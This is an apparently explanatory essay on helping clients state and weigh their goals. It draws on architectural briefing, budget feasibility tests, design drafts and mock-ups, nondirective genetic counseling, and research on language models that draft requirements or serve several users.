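A client can agree to every goal in the grid as long as none of them has a price. The needs step, which *Problem Seeking* calls a feasibility test, adds one. Suppose the rooms on the school's list come to 3,000 square metres. The building also needs corridors, stairs, walls, toilets and space for machinery. Architects estimate the total by dividing the area of the rooms by the building's efficiency, which is the share of the floor area that the rooms take up. If the efficiency is 60% and construction costs $4,000 per square metre, the calculation is

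3,000 ÷ 0.60 = 5,000 square metres

5,000 × $4,000 = $20 million.

The budget is $16 million, so the client has to say what gives way.

| What gives way | Rooms (m²) | Whole building (m²) | Cost per m² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,000 | 5,000 | $4,000 | $20.0 million |
| Rooms | 2,400 | 4,000 | $4,000 | $16.0 million |
| Quality | 3,000 | 5,000 | $3,200 | $16.0 million |
| Corridors and other shared space | 3,000 | 4,286 | $4,000 | $17.1 million |
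| Shared space and some rooms | 2,800 | 4,000 | $4,000 | $16.0 million |

The last two rows assume 70% efficiency. *The Architect's Portable Handbook* rates 60% as "Excellent" and 70% as "Austere". Fitting all the rooms into the budget by raising efficiency alone would require 75%, which the handbook calls "Meager" and places outside the common range.

Suppose a theatre and its backstage rooms account for 600 of the 3,000 square metres. The chair of the school's board would rather have cheaper floors and windows than lose the theatre, while the teachers would give up the theatre to keep their classrooms quiet. Both had sincerely supported a theatre and quiet classrooms without ranking them. The shortfall gives them a reason to rank the two, and it gives the brief-writer a reason to ask why the theatre matters. If the chair wants somewhere for parents to gather, a larger dining hall might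 be enough.

The school could also build the theatre later if the client wants it but doesn't need it on opening day. Cheaper windows might raise the heating bill, so the grid includes running costs as well as the initial budget. If the board pays for construction and the school pays for heating, a saving for the board becomes an expense for the school.

The brief-writer's assumptions affect how much the client has to give up. At 65% efficiency, the same rooms would need about 4,615 square metres and cost $18.5 million, reducing the shortfall from $4 million to $2.5 million. Inflation would increase the shortfall. WBDG advises projecting costs to the middle of construction, so if that is two years away and prices rise 4% a year, the original $20 million becomes $21.6 million. The client must also pay for fees, furniture and a reserve for unexpected costs. The brief-writer should show the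 assumptions along with the total, so the client can tell how much of the shortfall depends on guesses. Comparing the proposed rooms with the client's present building also helps, because people can picture space they already use.

Some evidence suggests that numbers make a brief more useful. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Koronis and colleagues on what makes a good design brief. In that research, quantitative requirements such as size and price range could be very effective when the aim was an appropriate design. When the aim was novelty, the researchers advised against showing designers pictures of existing solutions.

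### When the client is many people

The school's board pays for the building, but teachers, pupils and cleaners work and study in it. WBDG suggests a committee that represents everyone affected, which for a college building would include the academic departments, the students, and the staff who run and maintain it. It also says the owner's willingness to let users take part is essential, though it bases this on professional experience and gives no figures.

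Peña and Parshall similarly put users on the project team and hold work sessions in which the client checks information and makes decisions. Their firm's brief-writers traditionally did this on the client's premises, which they called squatting. The 2012 edition offers video meetings as an alternative. Brief-writers who spend a few days on site can probably see things they would miss in a meeting, such as where a school's pupils gather between lessons.

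The committee needs to know at the start how much power it has and how it will decide. In the college example, it can only make recommendations to the college authorities. It could agree on these by majority or by consensus, and the choice may affect which goals it keeps. If six heads of department vote on the school's cuts, each has a reason to protect their own rooms, and perhaps nobody will speak up for the corridors. Consensus would let the head of drama block any plan that cuts the theatre. The caretaker, who knows how crowded a narrow corridor gets when 500 pupils change classrooms, might have one vote or none.

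Even with a committee, the people who pay for a building have more power than the people who use it. The board can still keep the theatre over the teachers' objections. But if the brief records who wanted what, the board will at least know what it is overruling. A brief that lists only the agreed goals hides the disagreement, and the architect may not learn of it until a teacher complains after the drawings are finished.

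Owners differ greatly in how much they write down. In *A problem well stated*, an article for the American Institute of Architects, Lough writes that a developer might ask for a luxury apartment tower in little more than a paragraph, while a law firm might supply a small book of requirements. Lough thinks most projects start with an insufficient statement of the problem, but a long brief can be poor too, as when some large organisations give architects outdated standards for roofs or door hardware.

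### Evidence that briefing methods work

Peña and Parshall base their confidence in the method on some 60 years of professional use. Long use shows that architects find it workable, and perhaps that clients will pay for it, but not that clients end up with better buildings than they would have without it. Parshall's firm, HOK, also owns the trademark on the name Problem Seeking.

Independent evaluations are small. Smith, Kenley and Wyatt (1998), in *Evaluating the client briefing problem*, tried three briefing techniques in the design studio of a university school of architecture and building, then surveyed the student architects about them. They concluded that no single technique was likely to be best in every situation, but that the client's strategic objectives should be clear before the design team begins. They also discussed resistance to analytical techniques in the culture of design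 studios. They wrote that tangible improvements remained elusive after ten years of research on briefing.

This test measured what student architects thought of the techniques. Whether they enjoyed filling in a grid may not show how well it helped them understand the client.

Later work used real clients and a method called strategic needs analysis. *Strategic Needs Analysis*, by Smith and Jackson, describes software-supported workshops that review the client's objectives, propose alternatives and make the participants choose, and it reports a trial of the method on a case in Melbourne. *To build or not to build?* (Smith, Love and Wyatt, 2001) applied the method to two projects and concluded that it helped clients identify their strategic needs.

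The most systematic of these evaluations, *A method for strategic client briefing* (Smith, Wyatt and Jackson, 2003), covered six projects. After each workshop, participants assessed it on 41 attributes of the briefing process. The ratings showed strengths and weaknesses, and the researchers changed the method in response. That makes the favourable findings a little more credible, but the researchers were still judging their own method by the opinions of people who had just taken part and couldn't yet know whether they would like the building. To find that out, researchers would have to brief similar projects in different ways and ask the users, after a year or two in the building, which of their goals it met.

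### The objection that goals are not facts

Peña and Parshall want the brief finished before anyone starts to design. They compare a designer who starts sooner to a tailor who cuts the cloth without measuring the customer. The comparison is flawed because a customer's measurements exist before the tailor takes them, while the school's board may have had no preference between a theatre and quiet classrooms until the brief-writer showed them the shortfall.

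Since the 1960s, some architectural theorists have objected to treating design as solving a problem defined in advance. If people form preferences while being asked about them, a brief-writer who treats their stated goals as facts may record a passing answer as a fixed requirement. In Slovic's comparison, a brief-writer who follows the manual literally would be closer to an archaeologist uncovering existing preferences than to an architect helping to build them.

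The way designers ask can also serve their own interests. Paludan and colleagues cite advice by Lee and colleagues that designers ask clients about mood and tone instead of examples of styles they like, partly to keep their own creative freedom. That may well lead to better designs, but a client who would have pointed to a plain brick library loses the easiest way to say what they want. Peña and Parshall also expect a brief-writer to separate wants from needs, which requires somebody to decide that the theatre is only a want.

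The method is less rigid than the tailor example suggests. *Problem Seeking* describes it as a heuristic, which reduces guesswork but doesn't guarantee the right answer. It also recommends working on the first four steps together so that each can correct the others. The budget test may help clients form preferences, although the manual presents it as a check on what they need. The objection is strongest against the rule that nobody may sketch until the brief is complete, since many architects expect some goals to emerge only when the client sees a design. A brief-writer can allow for this by noting which goals the client brought to the project and which they settled on in an hour-long meeting about cuts, so that the second group can be reviewed before construction.

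### When one user speaks for a group

An AI assistant often receives a group's request from one person. A head teacher who types "write a brief for our new school" may be passing on what the staff want, guessing at it, or leaving it out. The assistant could ask who will pay for the building, who will use it, and whether anyone has consulted them. If the head doesn't know what the teachers think, the assistant should state that in the brief instead of presenting the head's guess as the teachers' goal.

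Researchers have begun to design assistants that several people can instruct directly. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), each user has a level of authority and a priority weight, and the agent has to choose actions that affect everyone. It must not satisfy a junior user's request at the expense of a senior user's conflicting one, and it may reveal private information only to people authorised to see it. The researchers fixed the weights in advance and left the harder problem of combining people's preferences to future work. *Harness-MU* (2026) also gives more weight to users with more authority, and protects the core goals of those with the most.

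Such rules make sense when an employee asks an agent to undo a manager's decision, but they suit a brief less well because the agent can settle a conflict without anyone noticing it. If the head wants a theatre and forty teachers want wider corridors, an agent that follows rank will draft a brief that includes the theatre and doesn't mention the disagreement. A teacher may also tell the agent in confidence that the theatre would stand empty, and the agent must decide how much of the objection it can pass on. The committee has the same problem with people who are shy, but its members can see who is in the room.

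### Briefs and requirements drafted by models

Software developers write lists of requirements that a program must meet, which are similar to briefs, and most recent tests of language models in this area use such lists. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, the transcripts of 12 interviews at a cybersecurity company. The interviews lasted about an hour and had three participants on average. The model had to list the requirements that people had stated, then infer others from their complaints, their routines and the company's existing software.

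The difficulty in finding the stated requirements was to avoid adding others. The researchers tried four settings that control how much a model's output varies. At the best setting, the model listed 22 requirements, including every one the researchers had found themselves, but 27% of its list did not match anything on theirs. At the worst setting, 59% did not match. Because the researchers identified the best setting using the same 12 transcripts, the model might do somewhat worse on new ones.

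Two experts from the company, neither of whom had worked on the paper, then judged the inferred requirements by how much time they would save. On average, they rated 75% as useful. This is a promising result for unstated goals, but a requirement can be useful to the company without being wanted by the people it affects. In one interview, a participant asked for information on analysts' performance to be collected in one place. The model inferred, among other things, a need to transcribe and screen the analysts' calls automatically, which it estimated would save 30 to 60 minutes of checking per analyst each month. The analysts might not want software listening to nearly all their calls, but the experts' ratings measured only the time saved.

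The system links each requirement to the transcript passage that prompted it. In a school's brief, such links would let the board see whether a goal came from a teacher, the chair or the model.

Models can also help people word requirements they have already thought of. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), rewritten requirements received higher ratings than the originals for readability, reasoning, lack of ambiguity and fit with what the person meant. But the rewriting occasionally changed the meaning. An architect may miss such an error, because a clearly worded requirement gives them no reason to ask again, as a vague one would.

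Tests closer to architecture have looked at how models collect information for a brief. Paludan and colleagues interviewed 11 designers, including architects, one of whom made the remark about misspending 100 hours. The researchers then built a questionnaire for clients to complete before first meeting a designer, and tried four versions on 50 people playing clients. Some versions had a conversational AI and some offered a choice of answers. Each feature made the answers clearer but led people to rate the tool as less dependable. Those who had the AI also found the tool less efficient. The participants were describing hypothetical projects, so they had no real budget to keep to.

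The same paper cites a study by Zhu and colleagues in which senior designers wrote briefs with ChatGPT's help. They finished much faster and had a better experience. That matters to a small firm, but it doesn't show whether the briefs were better for clients.

A model may be most useful for interviewing more people than a brief-writer has time to. *LLMREI* (2025), which tested a model in 33 simulated interviews, proposes using it to gather preliminary requirements from many people, so that human analysts can focus on the details and on anything the model missed. A school could have the model interview all its teachers, then use the committee's time to discuss their disagreements.

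An assistant can do the budget test for almost any group request. Suppose a user wants to book a seven-night family reunion for 12 people at $90 per person per night, and her parents have offered to pay $6,000. The total is $7,560. It would be better for the assistant to show her the shortfall and two ways to close it than to silently pick a cheaper hotel. The family could stay five nights at the same price, for $5,400, or seven nights at about $71 per person per night. The assistant could then ask whether her parents or the whole family should decide, and whether the relatives asked for seven nights or she assumed they would want them.

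## Showing drafts to clients who cannot describe what they want

The school's board can agree on a budget and four common rooms without knowing what a good common room looks like. Few clients could tell an architect what proportions the room should have or where its doors should go. But a teacher who sees a drawing of a long room with one door may notice at once that older pupils would block the way in. Architects therefore show clients drafts and learn from their reactions what the brief left out.

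The kind of draft determines what the client can judge. A rough sketch shows how rooms connect, and the architect can redraw it in minutes. A scale model lets the client see the building from several sides. A client visiting an existing building can hear how loud the corridors get, though that building suits somebody else's needs. In a full-size mock-up, often made of cardboard, clients can try doing their own work.

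### Whether the brief can come first

Using drafts to learn what a client wants breaks Peña and Parshall's rule that the brief must be finished before design begins. Many design researchers think this order is wrong, because people come to understand a problem partly by trying to solve it.

*Creativity in the design process* (Dorst and Cross, 2001) reports on nine experienced industrial designers who were given two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train, thinking aloud as they worked. All nine interpreted the assignment differently. Some began by deciding whether the manufacturer, the railway, the passengers or the cleaners mattered most. One thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor, then was shocked to learn that the train's toilets already worked that way. He decided to change the toilets too, started sketching a container that would suck in and compress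 litter, and asked to discuss his interpretation of the task with the railway.

Dorst and Cross describe this as the problem and the solution developing together. A designer notices a pattern in the problem, sketches part of a solution around it, and then sees the problem differently. For example, all nine designers learned that newspapers made up 40% of the litter, decided to collect them separately, and reworked the task around that idea.

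*Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* found that design teams regularly moved between problem and solution, and that the team leader often started the move. *Designing in Complexity* cites Lawson's 1979 work, among others, as evidence that experienced designers often explore a problem by proposing solutions. Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work, argued that the constraints on a design are often negotiable.

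This research describes how designers work but doesn't prove that clients benefit. Five judges gave the designer who questioned the toilets the highest score for creativity and the second-highest overall. But the concept that ranked second for creativity ranked last overall. A railway that wanted only better bins might also have objected to paying for new toilets.

The rule works best for requirements the client can state in advance and that are expensive to change, such as the budget, the floor area and safety regulations. It works badly for goals the client recognises only on seeing a design. An architect can settle the stated requirements first and keep the other goals provisional. A panel of healthcare design experts in *Designing a Patient Room as a Fall Protection Strategy* treats the brief as a "living" document that evolves during design. The client still needs a date for finalising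 the brief, because a builder can't price a plan that keeps changing.

### One draft or several

In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results*, Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010) had 33 people, none of them professional designers, make web advertisements for a student-run magazine. Everyone made five drafts and a final version, with the same amount of time and criticism. One group received comments after every draft, while the other received comments on the first three drafts together and then on the next two.

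The researchers ran the final ads on MySpace. In the first five days, when the site showed each group's ads about equally often, the ads from the group with batched comments got 44 clicks and the others got 26. Over the full 15 days, the gap narrowed to 445 clicks per million showings for the batched group against 398 for the other. Dow and colleagues found this difference significant, but a simple comparison of total clicks can't rule out chance. Magazine editors and advertising professionals also rated the batched group's ads higher, at 24.4 out of 50 against 21.7.

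Eight of the 17 people who received comments on one draft at a time described the comments as negative, compared with none of the 16 in the other group. The researchers suggest that people with only one draft take criticism of it personally.

A second experiment separated the effect of making several drafts from the effect of showing them. In *Prototyping Dynamics* (Dow, Fortuna and colleagues, 2011), 84 people worked in pairs on ads for a charity. Each person spent 30 minutes making either three drafts or one, discussed the work with their partner for ten minutes, and then made a final ad alone.

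| What each person showed their partner | Clicks per million showings | Average rating (1 to 7) | Change in rapport score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three drafts | 1,072 | 3.9 | +0.9 |
| The best of three drafts | 735 | 3.6 | −1.8 |
| The only draft they made | 775 | 3.7 | −2.1 |

People who made three drafts and showed only their favourite did no better than people who made one. An architect who sketches many ideas privately and shows the client only the best may therefore gain little from the extra sketches. Partners who saw all three drafts also borrowed more features from each other, 32 compared with 18 and 19 in the other groups. However, the partners were amateurs designing their own ads, and in both experiments the ads that experts liked were not reliably the ones people clicked on.

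In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006), Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues showed drafts to people who were only users. They made three paper versions of a touchscreen thermostat, one based on dials, one on drop-down lists and one on timelines, and had someone move the paper parts as participants pressed them. Thirty-six participants tried one version each, and 12 tried all three.

Participants rated each design lower when they had seen the alternatives. The dial version fell from 9.1 to 8.1 out of 10 and the timeline version from 7.9 to 6.9, while a smaller fall for the drop-down version was not statistically significant. In a sample of the recordings, people who had seen all three made less than half as many positive comments about each design. Three of the 12 people who saw all three versions rejected one, compared with none of the 36 who saw a single version, though those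 12 each had three times as many designs to reject.

Politeness probably explains part of the difference. A participant who sees only one design may assume that the designer is committed to it, and so criticize it less. But people with nothing to compare it to may also have trouble finding faults, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Seeing three versions didn't lead people to make more substantial suggestions for improvement. They could point out what was wrong with a thermostat more easily than they could say how to fix it.

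### Mock-ups that changed what users asked for

The people who will work in a building may need something more realistic than a drawing. While planning a $1.5 billion hospital, Children's Healthcare of Atlanta built full-size cardboard versions of its clinical areas in a warehouse. Colman, Chelette and colleagues (2024), in *The Business Case for Simulation-based Hospital Design Testing*, report that 883 staff acted out 146 episodes of care there over 41 days, with a discussion after each episode.

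The staff found 722 potential problems, and the architects changed the design to deal with 413 of them. In one area, a nursing desk blocked the view of the head of a patient's bed. In the emergency department, misaligned hallways pinned staff between the walls and the bed they were pushing. A nurse listing requirements in a meeting could easily have left out both points. *SAFEE*, which describes the discussion method, shows how one episode could produce several requirements. After staff described one task, the architects put the respiratory equipment room beside the supply room, enlarged it, and made it accessible from both sides.

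The testing cost about $1.7 million, roughly 0.1% of the budget. Colman and colleagues estimate that it avoided $91 million in alterations after construction. That estimate is probably too high, because they assume the hospital would have paid for every alteration, though they acknowledge that ordinary design reviews might have caught some of the problems. They also put 117 of the alterations at over $1 million each, which would add up to more than $91 million unless some of them shared costs.

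*Comparing the Effectiveness of Four Different Design Media* (Wingler, Machry and colleagues, 2019) examined how clinicians responded to floor plans, perspective images, virtual mock-ups and physical mock-ups. Plans and images gave the clinicians little useful information. Mock-ups led them to propose more changes, such as adding, dropping or moving features. Physical mock-ups worked best, according to Healthcare Design's *Research Brief* (2019). The study was exploratory and qualitative, so it doesn't establish how large the advantage was or whether the extra proposals led to better rooms.

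A virtual mock-up can answer some design questions well enough. Shultz and Jha (2021), in *Using Virtual Reality (VR) Mock-Ups for Evidence-Based Healthcare Facility Design Decisions*, had 12 nurses and three pharmacy technicians work in a virtual copy of an existing hospital medication room. The copy gave accurate results for routes, collisions, interruptions and task times when compared with video of the real room. The software could not record how people searched for things, so a hospital concerned about how nurses find supplies would need another method.

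### How drafts mislead

The first draft can narrow what a client considers. One participant who received comments after each draft told Dow and colleagues, "So I pretty much stuck with the same idea." A client who is still forming a preference may be even more likely to stay with the first idea.

Clients may also reject a good idea because it is unfamiliar. Saul Greenberg and Bill Buxton, who study how people use computers, warn that testing a design on users too early can suppress ideas that don't follow current conventions. In the thermostat experiment, the version based on drop-down lists held up best against the alternatives. Participants found it familiar, although the researchers thought it was arguably the least appropriate of the three. Teachers choosing between classroom layouts may prefer the one most like the classroom they have now.

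The hardest failure to notice is a client approving a drawing that they can't read. Serpa and Eloy (2020), in *How non-designers understand the architecture design project*, studied a couple who had commissioned a house and ten people connected with a planned energy centre. An architect presented each project with the usual plans and realistic computer images. The 12 participants then rated whether the explanation had been enough to understand the whole space, giving an average of 6.8 out of 7. After exploring the design in virtual reality, they gave an average of 6.4 to the statement that they now understood the room sizes better. Even people who knew the project well noticed things they had missed, such as the width of a connection between rooms.

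Serpa and Eloy suggest that participants may have wanted to seem competent or please the researcher, or may not have known what they had failed to understand. The study gives architects good reason to doubt clients who say the plans are clear. It doesn't prove that virtual reality works better, since everyone saw it second and nobody tested their understanding.

### A procedure for showing drafts

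Three drafts is a reasonable number to start with. Both *Prototyping Dynamics* and the thermostat experiment used three, though neither compared three with two or five. A design executive quoted by Tohidi and colleagues considered five the minimum for an early formal review, but clients may have less patience than a design department. Drawing three complete school buildings would cost too much, so the architect can offer three versions of one part, such as the common room.

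The drafts should differ on whatever the client has not yet decided. For the common room, the architect might draw one large hall, a room divided into alcoves, and a room that doubles as a corridor. The architect would learn nothing about the client's preferred layout from drafts that varied only in color, and couldn't tell which difference mattered if everything varied. Including a conventional option for comparison can help. In *Ending the single versus multi-bedroom debate*, designers of stroke rehabilitation rooms set three new designs beside a typical two-bed room.

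Rough drawings suit early decisions about layout because they show clients that the architect can still change things. Clients need samples to choose materials, and a full-size mock-up, even if it is only tape on a gym floor, to judge how they would move through the space.

The architect should ask clients to use a draft before judging it. For example, a school's architect might ask a teacher, "It's raining at lunchtime and 105 pupils come in. Where do they go, and where do they put their coats?" A teacher who can't answer may not be able to read the drawing. The architect can then ask which version the teacher would rule out, and what they would be sorry to lose from that version. Judging by the thermostat experiment, asking "How would you improve it?" is less likely to help. Architects should keep their own favourite to themselves until the client has finished.

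Afterwards, the architect should add any new goal to the brief and check what it requires, since alcoves might need more floor area than an open hall. This process can continue indefinitely if every draft raises new wishes. Colman and colleagues recommend two rounds of mock-up testing on a nearly final design, using the second to check that the changes haven't caused new problems.

### When a draft costs almost nothing

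An architect might take days to prepare three drafts, while an AI assistant can write three versions of a letter in seconds. The main drawback is then the time the user spends reading them. At 240 words a minute, three 600-word letters take seven and a half minutes to read, far longer than it takes to answer a simple question. Three 60-word openings take 45 seconds and may be enough for the user to choose a tone.

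There is little direct evidence on whether showing clients alternatives works better than asking them questions. The essay example in *DiscoverLLM*, in which the user needed to see two unsuitable drafts, illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. An assistant that shows drafts should ask for reactions while users can still see the drafts, because users of the decision tool InDecision soon forgot the criteria they had thought of when looking at options.

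Wen and colleagues found that every research agent they tested most often answered incomplete questions without noticing the gap. When agents did notice, they usually stated their assumptions and went ahead rather than asking the user. Like a single draft, a stated assumption gives the user something to correct but nothing to compare it with. An assistant that sees two plausible readings of a question could give a short answer to each and let the user choose which to expand.

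Showing a user several quick drafts is useful only if the drafts differ. All nine designers in Dorst and Cross's study thought the newspaper idea was original, but all 21 students in earlier studies of the same assignment had thought of it too. Several drafts from one model could be at least as similar as the designers' ideas were. The assistant should choose what to vary and tell the user, for instance by labelling one letter "apologises first" and another "starts with the new delivery date". Users probably have less reason to be polite to an assistant than to an architect, but they can still rate a draft too highly when they have seen no other.

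Image generators offer architects' clients a similar shortcut, since a client can produce pictures of a common room until one looks right. The experiments on drafts described above all predate the wide use of these tools, so the tools' effect on clients has to be inferred. The pictures could help a client who lacks words for a mood or a style. They could also make the client more likely to fix on an early image or misjudge a space, because a realistic picture looks finished and gives no dimensions or price. An architect could ask what the client likes about the picture, then test that feature in a plan. If the board becomes attached to a double-height common room with an oak ceiling, the architect should work out the cost before the next meeting, because the school's original list of rooms was already $4 million over budget.

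## Helping a client weigh goals without choosing for them

The school's board can change its mind after seeing a drawing of its common room and finding out the price, but a client who takes a genetic test can't unlearn the result. Imagine a 34-year-old woman whose father has Huntington's disease, an incurable disorder that gradually damages movement, thinking and mood. She has a 50% chance of having inherited it. She wants to know whether she has because she and her partner are thinking about children. She also wants not to know, because after a bad result she would spend her remaining healthy years expecting the disease. She can state both goals clearly, so asking her again what she wants would produce the same two answers. She needs help weighing them, and genetic counselors have traditionally held that they should give this help without favoring either choice.

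### Where nondirectiveness comes from

This principle, nondirectiveness, comes from the psychologist Carl Rogers. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (Doheny, Dimond and colleagues, 2026) summarises how his 1942 book distinguishes directive from nondirective counseling. A directive counselor defines the client's problem, identifies its causes and suggests solutions. In nondirective counseling, the client defines the problem and her own goals, and the counselor helps her find ways to reach them.

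Genetic counselors also adopted the principle to separate themselves from eugenics, the movement that tried to improve populations by controlling who had children. *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* traces the ideal of nondirectiveness to the profession's wish to distance itself from state control of reproduction. The American geneticist Sheldon Reed coined the term "genetic counseling" two years after the Second World War. According to *Genetic counseling*, a review of German practice, Reed thought of it as "a kind of social work without eugenic connotations", serving individual families, whereas eugenics had claimed to serve society. The first master's program opened at Sarah Lawrence College in 1969. German and Swiss law now requires nondirective counseling before prenatal tests and before tests that predict disease in people without symptoms.

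The principle suits the woman with the 50% risk. A test result would barely change her medical care, so the counselor has no medical reason to prefer either choice, and the woman and her family would live with the consequences.

### Whether counselors stay neutral

In *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling*, Michie and colleagues (1997) looked for steering in transcripts of 131 consultations. On average, a counselor gave advice 5.8 times per consultation, evaluated the client's behavior, thoughts or emotions 5.8 times, and selectively reinforced some of them 1.7 times. Half of the clients who faced a decision felt that the counselor had steered them, and none of the 11 counselors rated their own style as "not at all" directive.

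The counts may exaggerate the pressure on clients, since advice to bring a relative next time would presumably count as much as advice to take the test. More important for counselors, the three measures were unrelated. Clients didn't feel more steered when the transcript contained more directive statements, or when the counselor reported a more directive style. A counselor who avoids giving advice therefore can't assume that the client feels free to choose.

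None of the three measures was linked to clients' anxiety or their satisfaction with the information, so the study doesn't show that steering hurt anyone. But counselors gave more advice to clients of lower socioeconomic status, which is hard to defend if every client is supposed to decide for herself. Counselors with training in counseling were also more likely to make evaluative statements, so the training did not make them neutral.

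Practitioners disagree about what the principle requires. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* (Eichinger, Elger and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 20 doctors who counsel families about genetic tests. Some thought they should give neutral information and then leave the family to decide. Others challenged families who said no, to make sure they had thought it through, or gave their own opinion when asked. Some thought they could recommend or even steer, as long as they didn't give orders. Several considered neutrality impossible because a doctor's choice of facts, wording and facial expressions reveals an opinion. Many thought neutrality mattered most in decisions about ending a pregnancy, but one doctor dropped it when a termination seemed ethically unjustified.

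Some of the doctors also questioned whether neutrality is kind. One called it "cruel for the patient", and another described parents as completely overwhelmed by having to decide alone whether to end a pregnancy. American counselors have long had similar doubts. *The relationship of nondirectiveness to genetic counseling* (Weil, Ormond and colleagues, 2006) reports on a 2003 workshop where counselors described struggling to adapt their training to their jobs. Many supported varying how strictly they followed the principle. The bioethicist Leila Jamal goes further in *Re-examining Nondirectiveness*, an article from the National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC), arguing that recommendations can be desirable now that genetic information has more medical uses.

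These criticisms count against neutrality more than against letting the client decide. A counselor who frowns is not neutral, but the client can still make her own choice. There is also some evidence that clients value that choice. In the survey by MacFarlane and colleagues, clients who felt that their counselor supported their autonomy reported a stronger bond with the counselor, though they could have given both answers simply because they liked the counselor.

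### What could replace it

American researchers and educators in genetic counseling developed the reciprocal-engagement model, which keeps the client's autonomy but makes it one of five principles. The others are that genetic information is essential, that the relationship between counselor and client matters, that clients are resilient, and that their emotions make a difference. Under this model, a counselor who recites the odds of Huntington's disease neutrally but ignores the client's tears has done the job badly.

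The model also has 17 goals, but its first version included little guidance on how to reach them. *Elaboration of the Reciprocal-Engagement Model of Genetic Counseling Practice* (2017) extracted 337 strategies from focus groups, sorted them into 15 types, and compared these with counselors' own examples of successful and unsuccessful sessions. The successful sessions most often featured giving information and using psychosocial skills. The unsuccessful ones most often lacked good information-giving or a working alliance, which means a personal bond and agreement on goals and tasks. Because counselors chose the examples and decided which sessions had succeeded, the findings support the model as a description of what counselors value, but they don't show that clients make better decisions.

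Resnicow, Delacroix and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling*, propose instead that counselors stay neutral about some tests and openly favor others. Motivational interviewing, which began as a treatment for alcohol problems, helps people talk themselves into changing. Resnicow and colleagues would use it to persuade clients to take a test when the test has a reasonable chance of finding something that would substantially change treatment or screening, and there is good evidence that the change would help. Tests for Lynch syndrome, which raises the risk of bowel and other cancers, meet this standard, but tests for Huntington's disease don't.

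| | Persuasive conversation | Neutral conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Test for Lynch syndrome | Test for Huntington's disease |
| What the counselor draws out | Mainly the client's reasons for testing | Reasons on both sides |
| Follow-up after the client rates the test's importance from 0 to 10 | Mainly "Why not a lower number?" | Also "Why not a higher number?" |
| Chart of pros and cons | Less suitable | Suitable |
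| Who decides | The client | The client |

A counselor can easily tilt the conversation with the follow-up questions. A client who rates the test at five and has to explain why she didn't say three will list reasons for taking it. Motivational interviewing relies on the idea that people become more committed to a position as they argue for it. That helps someone who wants to stop smoking, but if a client's preference is still forming, a counselor who asks only one of the two questions may create it.

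Hundreds of trials have tested motivational interviewing, and it works for many health behaviors. But those trials measured whether people changed in a direction already judged to be good, so they provide little evidence about using it in neutral conversations. Resnicow and colleagues collected no new data. They acknowledge that some theorists wouldn't call a conversation without a direction motivational interviewing, and suggest that the goal of such a conversation could be a good decision, made with enough time, information and freedom.

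The proposal also depends on who decides which tests are clearly beneficial. Resnicow and colleagues would stay neutral in gray areas, where the benefit depends on the client's values. Yet they count telling relatives about a known hereditary condition as clearly beneficial. The client who hadn't spoken to her sister for four years might therefore face gentle persuasion to take a test and to call her sister. The medical case for doing so could be strong, but it doesn't account for how hard the call would be for her.

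### Reflecting both sides

When a client is torn between two goals, the simplest technique is to state both in one sentence, which Resnicow and colleagues call a double-sided reflection. After agreeing what the session is for, the counselor might tell the woman with the 50% risk, "On one hand, you want to know before you have a child, and on the other, you're afraid of losing the years when you feel well." If she had argued first for the test and then against it, she now hears both arguments together, without being told to resolve them.

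A reflection is a guess, and even a wrong one can help. The client might answer, "It isn't the years. I'm afraid my partner would start watching me for symptoms." The counselor now knows about a goal that hadn't come up, and can ask whether the client has talked to her partner about it.

Counselors can also reflect what a client hasn't mentioned. Resnicow and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to share a result with her sister but never brings up her brother. The counselor points out the omission and guesses that she isn't keen to talk to him. This is riskier because the guess may be based more on the counselor's idea of a family than on the client's.

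Even a sentence that gives both sides can favor one of them through its order. If a counselor always ends with the reasons for testing, those may be the ones that stay in the client's mind, so it makes sense to vary the order or ask the client to put both sides in her own words.

### Imagining each outcome

Next, the client imagines living with each result, and with no result. Doheny and colleagues observed 21 consultations with 15 people at risk of Huntington's disease in England and Wales between 2018 and 2020. Counselors pressed clients to say what a bad result would change and whether they would still be glad they had asked.

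This often exposed a gap in the client's reasoning. One woman, Rebecca, wanted to get the test "over and done with", although a bad result would have been only the beginning. A teenager, Kate, expected that a bad result would make her live life to the full. When the counselor asked whether she could do that anyway, she agreed, and said she just wanted to know. Richard, in his forties, hoped a bad result might push him to become a diving instructor, but he could also picture himself turning up at work drunk. Sandra had already changed her career and moved house in case she had the disease.

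The counselor can repeat the exercise for a good result. The woman deciding about children might find she would have them either way, in which case the test has lost its main purpose. Or she might say she would have them only after a good result, which makes the test much more important.

Nondirective questions can still put pressure on people. These clients couldn't get the test without a clinic's support, and some had to account for their decision over several visits. One man, John, said attending that day's appointment had cost him £60. Doheny and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that clients learn what a good reason sounds like and shape their answers to match. The researchers also think counselors focused too much on the individual. Rebecca's reasons may have included her family's need to prepare for a future without her, but the counselor asked mostly about her own fears.

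Doheny and colleagues suggest that counselors could help clients by describing what a convincing reason would include. That might help someone like Kate, who struggled to explain herself, but it could also teach clients to recite the right answer. The researchers observed no appointments after the one where clients got their results, so we can't tell from this study whether Richard's predictions about himself were accurate.

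### Answering "What would you do?"

A client may ask what the counselor would do in her place. *When the topic is you* (2013) surveyed 176 genetic counselors and interviewed some of them. It found that counselors said what they would do themselves, said what other clients had done, turned the question back to the client, or declined to answer.

One argument for answering is that clients have a right to ask for advice. Resnicow and colleagues distinguish autonomy from independence, since a client can freely decide to rely on someone else's judgment. An advisor who refuses to answer may also hide an opinion without removing its influence. One doctor told Eichinger and colleagues that most parents would read an opinion into the conversation anyway, so it was better to state it and put it in context. Another would answer but add that their own choice might not be the best one for the parents,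 and that nobody can be sure what they would do in a situation they have never faced. This doctor pointed out that such an answer takes five unpaid minutes.

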